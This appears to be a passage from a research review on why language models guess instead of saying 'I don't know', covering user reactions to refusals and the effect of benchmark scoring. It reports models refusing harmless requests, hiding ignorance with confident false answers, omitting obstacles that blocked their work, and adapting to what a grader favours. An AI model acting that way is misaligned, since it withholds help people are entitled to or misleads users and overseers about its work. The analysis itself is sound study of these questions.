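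Wording made a small difference. Technical refusals won slightly more often when they stayed close to the content of the prompt. Longer policy refusals also won more often, but longer technical refusals did not do significantly better. Policy refusals won somewhat more often when OpenAI's moderation software had flagged the prompt as harmful (11%, compared with 7% for other prompts). But the software had not flagged 70% of the prompts that models refused on policy grounds, and many of these were harmless requests, such as requests for jokes.

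Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge replies. In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that these models rated policy refusals more favorably than users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. Replacing human votes with model ratings might therefore reduce the penalty for following a safety rule but leave the penalty for admitting a limit largely unchanged.

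### Does a refusal end the conversation?

Chatbot Arena users are asked to compare models, so their votes don't show what they would do after a refusal in ordinary use. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined whether people sent another message after the model refused their first request, using logs from two free public chatbots. One set of logs was from 2023 and the other from 2023 to 2025.

People who make risky requests are less likely to continue a conversation whatever the reply, and models mostly refuse risky requests. Simply comparing refusals with other replies would therefore exaggerate how much a refusal reduces the chance that users continue. Users of Koala-13b, for example, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but adjusting for the content of the requests reduced the gap to 3 points.

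Kireyev's solution relies on language models choosing their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In ten conversations, GPT-4 Turbo received the same request, word for word, for the synopsis of an episode in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotizes her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once. Because the requests were identical, chance largely decided which conversation got the answer.

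Exact duplicates are too rare to support the whole analysis, so the main method extends the idea to similar prompts:

1. A language model labels each first reply as a refusal or not.
2. Software turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and adds a score for how risky it is.
3. Statistical models use these numbers to estimate $e$, the probability that the chatbot refuses the prompt, and $m$, the probability that the user continues if it doesn't.
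4. The method compares what refused users did with $m$, then uses the conversations without a refusal to correct errors in $m$.

If $Y$ is 1 when the user sends another message and 0 otherwise, and $n_R$ is the number of refused conversations, the estimated effect is

$$\frac{1}{n_R}\left[\sum_{\text{refused}}(Y-m)-\sum_{\text{not refused}}\frac{e}{1-e}(Y-m)\right].$$

In one refused *Encanto* conversation, $m$ was 0.29 and the user did not continue, so the conversation adds −0.29 to the first sum. The weight $e/(1-e)$ gives more influence to answered prompts that the chatbot would usually have refused, because they are the best comparison.

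Kireyev obtained 13 precise estimates, all covering only prompts with some measurable risk. The "extra risky" samples contain more of these prompts from the same chatbot.

| Model | Sample | Change in chance of another message (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | extra risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | extra risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
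| Vicuna-33b | 2023 demo | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | extra risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | 2023 demo | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | extra risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to 1.8 |
| Koala-13b | 2023 demo | −3.1 | −6.4 to 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | extra risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | general | −1.0 | −2.4 to 0.4 |
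| GPT-4.1-mini | extra risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Llama-13b, before chat training | 2023 demo | 0.3 | −1.2 to 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | extra risky | 8.2 | −5.9 to 22.2 |

In seven of the 13 cases, refusals made users significantly less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. The method assumes that nothing besides the prompt's content and risk score affects both the refusal and the user's next step. For six of the estimates, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, but a weaker one could overturn some of the others.

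The smaller drops for newer models in the table partly reflect the smaller share of users who would have continued without a refusal. Kireyev's error analysis implies that refusals removed 24% to 51% of the follow-up messages in the seven significant cases. For GPT-4o's extra risky sample, the follow-up rate fell 2.9 points from about 10%, a 29% loss. For GPT-4 Turbo from January 2024, it fell 9.8 points from about 31%, a 32% loss. Relative to these baselines, refusals discouraged users about equally in both samples. The narrow interval for GPT-4.1-mini also suggests that few of its users continued after any reply, so a refusal could not lower the rate much.

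Users may continue a conversation after a refusal without being satisfied. Across the 13 samples, 58% of the follow-up messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model reply again and often produce the content it had refused. The apparent gain for that model therefore came from users persisting rather than being satisfied.

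This measure would be similarly ambiguous for replies that give no answer. A user who reads "I don't know the right dose without the dog's weight" has a good reason to send another message, while one who gets a convincing false answer may leave satisfied. More messages could mean a more useful reply or a more frustrating one. Kireyev notes that the method could also measure the effects of hedging, since models hedge in response to the same prompt in some conversations and not in others, but did not use it for this.

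The study measures only the next message in one conversation, not whether the user returns the next day. Its users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on free research sites. Kireyev cites a 2020 study by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues that followed users of a banking chatbot for longer. About 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single error that stopped the conversation from progressing, and 90% came after three or fewer. Such errors are closer to the experience of getting no answer. But the figures cover only people who left, so they don't show how likely an error is to drive someone away.

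### Would "I don't know" empty a chatbot?

In September 2025, Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, predicted a much larger effect. Kalai and colleagues had argued that models should abstain when uncertain. Xing responded that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, its users would soon leave. "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product," he told *Science*, in a passage reposted in Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*. A science column from KRWG (2026), a public broadcaster in New Mexico, repeats the argument, predicting that users would quickly turn to a rival for a definite, wrong answer.

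The 30% figure has a weak basis. Xing drew it from the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, but their 20% birthday example concerns a model that has only been through pretraining, not the share of users' questions a finished chatbot would have to decline. Many requests don't ask for an obscure fact. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users, whose tasks included coding, creative work, personal advice and companionship. A chatbot can also search the web before it declines to answer. The abstention rate also depends on the answer threshold, so a developer could choose a rate below 30% and accept more errors.

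Even at a 30% abstention rate, the effect on users depends on which answers the system withholds. Suppose one chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A second has the same knowledge but abstains on 30 of them, half of which it would have got wrong, so it gives 65 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Its users lose 15 right answers and avoid 15 wrong ones, so they are better off than the first chatbot's users if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

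But users would notice the loss much sooner than the gain. The second chatbot has a 97% chance of abstaining at least once in the first ten questions. Users would again have to check dozens of answers to detect the gain, an increase in the accuracy of its definite answers from 80% to 93%. This supports Xing's view that users would not give the system enough credit.

Users do notice some errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed active chatbot users in late 2025, mostly recruited from online technology forums. Of the 170 people who described their main frustration, 22.4% mentioned hallucination, more than any other problem, though people can report only the errors they notice. Another 15.3% mentioned censorship or excessive refusals.

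Awan and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two complaints, in which tighter filters reduce hallucination but increase censorship. This confuses refusing a request with admitting ignorance. A filter that blocks violent stories doesn't make a model's dates more accurate, and a model can admit it doesn't know a date and still write the story. Chatbots saying "I don't know" is not among the ten most common complaints, but this may be because they seldom say it.

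People who dislike a reply may still keep using the system. In a study by Nahar and colleagues, abstention hardly changed the final ratings, including people's intention to use the system again, but participants had no rival system to switch to.

### Must rivals follow?

If every chatbot abstained at the same rate, users would gain nothing by switching. Xing's prediction therefore depends on at least one good rival that keeps guessing, and on users being willing to switch to it.

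Many users could easily switch to another chatbot. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of respondents had used at least two chatbots in the past six months, and 53% at least three. Users in Zou's sample, weighted to represent American AI users, seemed more loyal. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%.

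People who use several chatbots can leave one more easily, but they also have less need to. If one chatbot answers "I don't know", they can ask another and return to the first for their next task. The first chatbot's developer then loses only that question, not the user. But if the second chatbot gives a confident guess, the user may conclude that it knows more and could start taking other questions to it.

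Research on policy refusals gives a partial indication of what might happen if competing chatbots followed different standards for abstaining. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena votes to model how users choose between models. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but gave better replies and kept larger market shares. The proprietary models' refusals allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. A cautious chatbot might similarly lose the questions it declined but keep most of its other business. However, the market shares were estimated from a model of votes, not from records of what people used or bought.

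In a small example of such specialization, the 26 Grok users in the survey by Awan and colleagues who rated their reasons for choosing it put its content policy first, at 3.69 out of 5. A University of Chicago account of user discussions about AI content filters quotes someone who feared triggering warnings and ended up "just not using it". People do sometimes choose or avoid a product because of its policy refusals, but these examples don't show how many do. Someone who objects to a rule may also not object to an answer of "I don't know".

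A developer could also specialize in the opposite direction and build a reputation for knowing its limits. Zou's results suggest that such a reputation might spread slowly. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use, but people who already trusted it were probably also more likely to try it. The survey also presents trust largely as responsible handling of sensitive information, which is different from accuracy.

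### When errors cost the customer money

The opposing case is that businesses in medicine, law and finance will pay for a system that abstains, because false answers cost them more than missing ones. The answer threshold shows how large this difference can be. Magzter's *SCIENTISTS FIND A NEW WAY TO SPOT AI HALLUCINATIONS*, a repost of a 2024 story in *TIME*, recalls two American lawyers who were fined $5,000 in 2023 after a court filing cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Suppose a correct citation saves a lawyer $50 of work, and every false one leads to a fine of that size. An answer is then worth having only if its chance of being right is above

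$$\frac{5{,}000}{5{,}000+50}\approx 99\%.$$

If only one false citation in 100 led to a fine, the average cost of a false citation would be $50 and the threshold would fall to 50%. Professional users therefore don't always need an extremely cautious system. It depends on how often they miss an error and what happens when they do. A lawyer who checks every citation, for example, can make good use of a system that guesses.

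The customer who buys a system is sometimes not the person who asks it questions. The same story reports that a tribunal made Air Canada honor a discount its support chatbot had mistakenly offered a passenger. The passenger benefited from the false answer, but the airline would have been better off if the chatbot had said "I don't know". Such a company has a reason to want abstentions even if its chatbot's users would rate them poorly. But the two cases, from 2023 and 2024, show only that errors can be expensive, not that buyers have since paid more for systems that abstain.

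Suppliers do cater to this demand. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports that Amazon offers businesses a tool that it says can filter out more than 75% of hallucinated replies, and that Anthropic's guide for developers recommends allowing a model to say "I don't know". The same model can therefore serve both markets, with a lower confidence threshold for answering in a consumer chatbot and a higher one in a legal or medical product. This weakens Xing's argument as a claim about AI systems in general, though it doesn't help people who ask a consumer chatbot medical questions. Neither example shows how many companies use these measures or whether those companies keep their customers.

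Employers could make cautious products less dependent on popularity. Zou found that individuals bought only 28% of paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 79% for ChatGPT. Employers and schools provided the rest. Copilot was the main assistant for only 4% of users, although 35% had used it in the past month. An organization can evidently buy an assistant that few of its members would choose as their favorite, so it could also buy one that abstains. The survey doesn't show whether reliability influenced these purchases.

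Zou also estimated what people would pay for certain features by having them choose between hypothetical subscriptions. Users valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month. The same method could estimate what users would pay for a chatbot that gives fewer false answers but leaves more questions unanswered, but the subscriptions differed only in price, human review, use of conversations for training and sponsored content. Awan and colleagues asked paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, and 20% of those who paid for ChatGPT said they would switch to a competitor. Awan and colleagues did not ask what users would do if the chatbot more often said it didn't know.

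A developer could test Xing's prediction by giving a random group of users a version with a higher confidence threshold for answering and counting how many still used it months later. A supplier to law firms or hospitals could compare contract renewals in the same way. None of the studies described here ran either test, so they don't estimate how many customers a system would lose or gain by abstaining more often.

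## How much guessing comes from the scoring of tests?

Models might guess even if nobody minded an honest "I don't know", because most tests give no points for that answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed this in 2025 to explain why models still hallucinate after post-training. They imagine two similar models, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. Suppose both know 60 of the answers on a 100-question test, and four of the second model's 40 guesses are right. The second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 36 false answers.

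Scoring can affect a model in two ways. Developers look at test results when choosing data, training methods and versions to release, so they tend to keep whatever raises scores. Many also train models directly on automatically checked answers, typically with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss the first way, but the second has better experimental evidence.

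### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in well-known public rankings of models. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to score replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a hallucination. Because this scoring rule includes a judgement about what users find helpful, the survey doesn't fully separate test scoring from human preference.

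In the version of their argument published in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues show how accuracy can hide a difference in honesty. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
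| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy alone, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. Only about 9% of its extra guesses were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

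The example also counts against a strong version of the theory. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy on this test, so developers can decide against guessing even when scoring gives them a reason to prefer it.

### Announcing the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. A right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0. By the formula for the answer threshold, a wrong answer must then lose $t/(1-t)$ points to make answering pay only above a confidence of $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. For 90%, it is 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for the 75% threshold, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has the correct figure.)

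Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some national exams, such as India's JEE, have used. The proposal differs from most earlier work on hallucination by telling the model the penalty and by changing the main benchmarks instead of adding another specialist one. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often scores best when the penalty is small, and one that abstains often scores best when it is large. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how often it guesses, so a single model can score best at every penalty level.

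In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would change which methods a developer adopts. They tried a simple remedy for hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. The other three models also lost accuracy, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the remedy.

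When the questions stated the scoring, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers changed the remedy so that the model never abstained and instead picked the better of its two answers, so that improvement shows the value of a second attempt rather than of abstention.

All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the remedy, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if it had never answered. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that scoring answers as right, wrong or missing leaves out hedged answers. A model could learn to abstain on tests with a stated penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation.

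### Models that barely respond to penalties

Other models have reacted even less to penalties for wrong answers. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

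With a penalty of 100, answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above about 99%. A model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time would lose an average of 9.1 points per question, while abstaining would score zero.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. But overconfidence could also explain why models answer despite the penalties. A model that wrongly puts its chance of being right at 99.9% would answer at every penalty in the study, even if it took the penalty fully into account. Abstention rates alone therefore don't show whether a model ignores the penalty or overestimates its chance of being right.

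The models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to penalties, perhaps because the questions were about obscure facts. A model may have learned to expect errors when recalling dates but not when solving mathematics problems. The two experiments also tested different models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the questions.

### What training on right answers does

AbstentionBench, the test of unanswerable questions by Kirichenko and colleagues, examines training more closely. It combines 20 datasets, including mathematics problems from which the researchers deleted information needed to solve them. A good reply points out that something is missing.

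The researchers compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average after reasoning training, and it fell even in mathematics and science, which the training had emphasized. Giving the models more room to reason generally made them more accurate on answerable problems, but it didn't improve their abstention and sometimes made it worse.

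The models often wrote down doubts while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. So at least some of the guessing came from how they chose a final answer, not from a failure to notice the problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version from each stage of later training:

1. The model learns from example replies.
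2. It learns from comparisons between preferred and rejected replies.
3. It earns rewards for answers that software can check, mostly in mathematics and instruction-following.

The first two stages mostly increased abstention on unanswerable questions, and the third reduced it. If preferences were the main source of guessing, we would expect nearly the opposite. However, abstention on questions with missing context, such as the dog's weight, dropped sharply in the first stage, before training used any comparisons or rewards.

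This is the most direct comparison of the two causes so far, but it covers one training recipe with the stages in a fixed order. If language models supplied some of the preferences, the second stage doesn't show what human preferences alone would do. The questions also matter, because people may well prefer a reply that corrects a false assumption to one that accepts it, and still dislike "I don't know" as an answer to a question about a birthday. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

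### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues tested the effect of the scoring rule by training copies of a small model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Every copy earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 points for saying "I don't know". Almost the only difference between the copies was the penalty for a wrong answer.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5 points, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on roughly 5 to 10% of easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20 points, it abstained on every puzzle.

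Early in training, the copy with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. Later, it abstained on only about 10% of them, while still abstaining on nearly all the hard ones. It seems to have learned first that abstaining was safe, and only afterwards which puzzles it could solve.

A second experiment used a larger model and harder competition-style mathematics. Two figures in the table, the share of right answers at a penalty of 10 and the share of missing answers at a penalty of 1, were calculated from the other published figures.

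| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 point removed almost half of the wrong answers, along with one right answer per 100 questions. The stricter penalty removed another 3.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 25 more right ones. It is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

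Little besides the penalty changed in these experiments, so they are good evidence that one scoring rule can cause guessing and another can reduce it. They don't show how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from scoring, because the models were small, every question had an answer that software could check, and the instructions explicitly allowed abstention.

An abstention can also help a system that keeps working on the question. When Mohamadi and colleagues passed each unanswered mathematics problem to a less cautious copy of the model, the combined system reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. It was slightly more accurate than the copy trained without a penalty, so a developer can sometimes use abstention to improve even an ordinary accuracy score.

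### How current models score

Some prominent tests now penalize errors. One is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Scores range from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels a right one, and there is no penalty for not answering, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

Scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored slightly above 0 when the test appeared. In one set of its 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. By about the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

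The leading models reach high scores in different ways. The table shows how four of them answered, as calculated from their published accuracy, scores and hallucination rates. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not correct. The figures for the two older models come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* and refer to the earlier, easier set of questions.

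| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher, 54 against 46, because it gives far fewer wrong answers. If their answers stayed the same, Carbon would score higher with any penalty above about half a point per wrong answer, and Fable with any smaller one. A buyer who ranked the models by accuracy would therefore choose Fable, while one who ranked them by this test would choose Carbon.

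The hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, after Artificial Analysis added the test to its main index of model intelligence. Kalai and colleagues would predict such a drop if a prominent ranking began to penalize errors, but the timing doesn't show that the ranking caused it.

Anthropic's models, by contrast, became less cautious under the same test. In November 2025 they led it because they hallucinated less than other models. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's score to accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures in the table imply a rate of about 69%. Penalizing errors in one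 well-known test therefore doesn't make every developer's models more cautious.

Accuracy also remains a selling point. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists among GPT-6.2 Astra's strengths the second-highest accuracy on this test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Accuracy doesn't measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have abstained.

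Developers have begun to cover this in their own reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's tests and risks, includes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported a problem that resembles hiding ignorance. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

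Training that rewards finished-looking work could explain such omissions, but OpenAI's result doesn't identify the cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the finding by Højmark and colleagues that an earlier OpenAI model adapted its behavior to what it believed its grader would favor.

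Tests can penalize policy refusals as well. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when the testers counted its refusals as failures. Anthropic evidently accepted the risk of a lower score for the sake of safety. A developer who cared as much about avoiding false answers could also accept a lower accuracy score.

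### Telling the two causes apart

Test scoring and human preference should affect tone differently. A grader that checks only the final answer gives "I'm not sure, but I think it's 1 January" the same credit as "1 January". Such scoring can explain why a model guesses a date, but not why it sounds certain. The bias of raters and reward models against hedging better explains the certainty.

For no-answer replies, the two pressures point in the same direction, and developers usually apply both to the same model. Removing one may not be enough. Suppose a developer trains a model on the sum of two rewards, a test score that deducts 3 points for errors and the satisfaction ratings from Nahar and colleagues. In those ratings, a correct answer beat a no-answer reply by about 2.32 points, and a false answer beat it by about 1.57. With no answer at 0, a correct answer earns 1 + 2.32 = 3.32 and a false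 one earns −3 + 1.57 = −1.43. The answer threshold is

$$\frac{1.43}{3.32+1.43}\approx 30\%,$$

far below the 75% that the penalty would produce on its own. If the developer kept the ratings but removed the penalty, the threshold would be below zero.

An experiment could measure both effects by training four copies of one model on the same questions:

| | Wrong answers score 0 | Wrong answers lose 3 points |
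|---|---|---|
| Preferences of ordinary raters | Copy A | Copy B |
| Preferences of raters who credit justified doubt | Copy C | Copy D |

The researchers would then ask all four copies new questions, without mentioning any penalty, and count how often each one guesses when it doesn't know. The difference between A and B would show the effect of test scoring, and the difference between A and C would show the effect of the raters. If B and C both keep guessing and only D abstains, either pressure is enough to cause guessing by itself, so fixing only the tests would achieve little.

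The researchers could include the effect of public rankings by saving several versions of each copy during training, then selecting one by accuracy and another by a score that penalizes errors. Since both versions would come from the same training run, any difference between them would be due to selection.

Even this experiment wouldn't give a single figure for how much guessing comes from the scoring of tests, because the result would depend on how heavily the researchers weighted each reward. A developer that used different weights could get a different answer.
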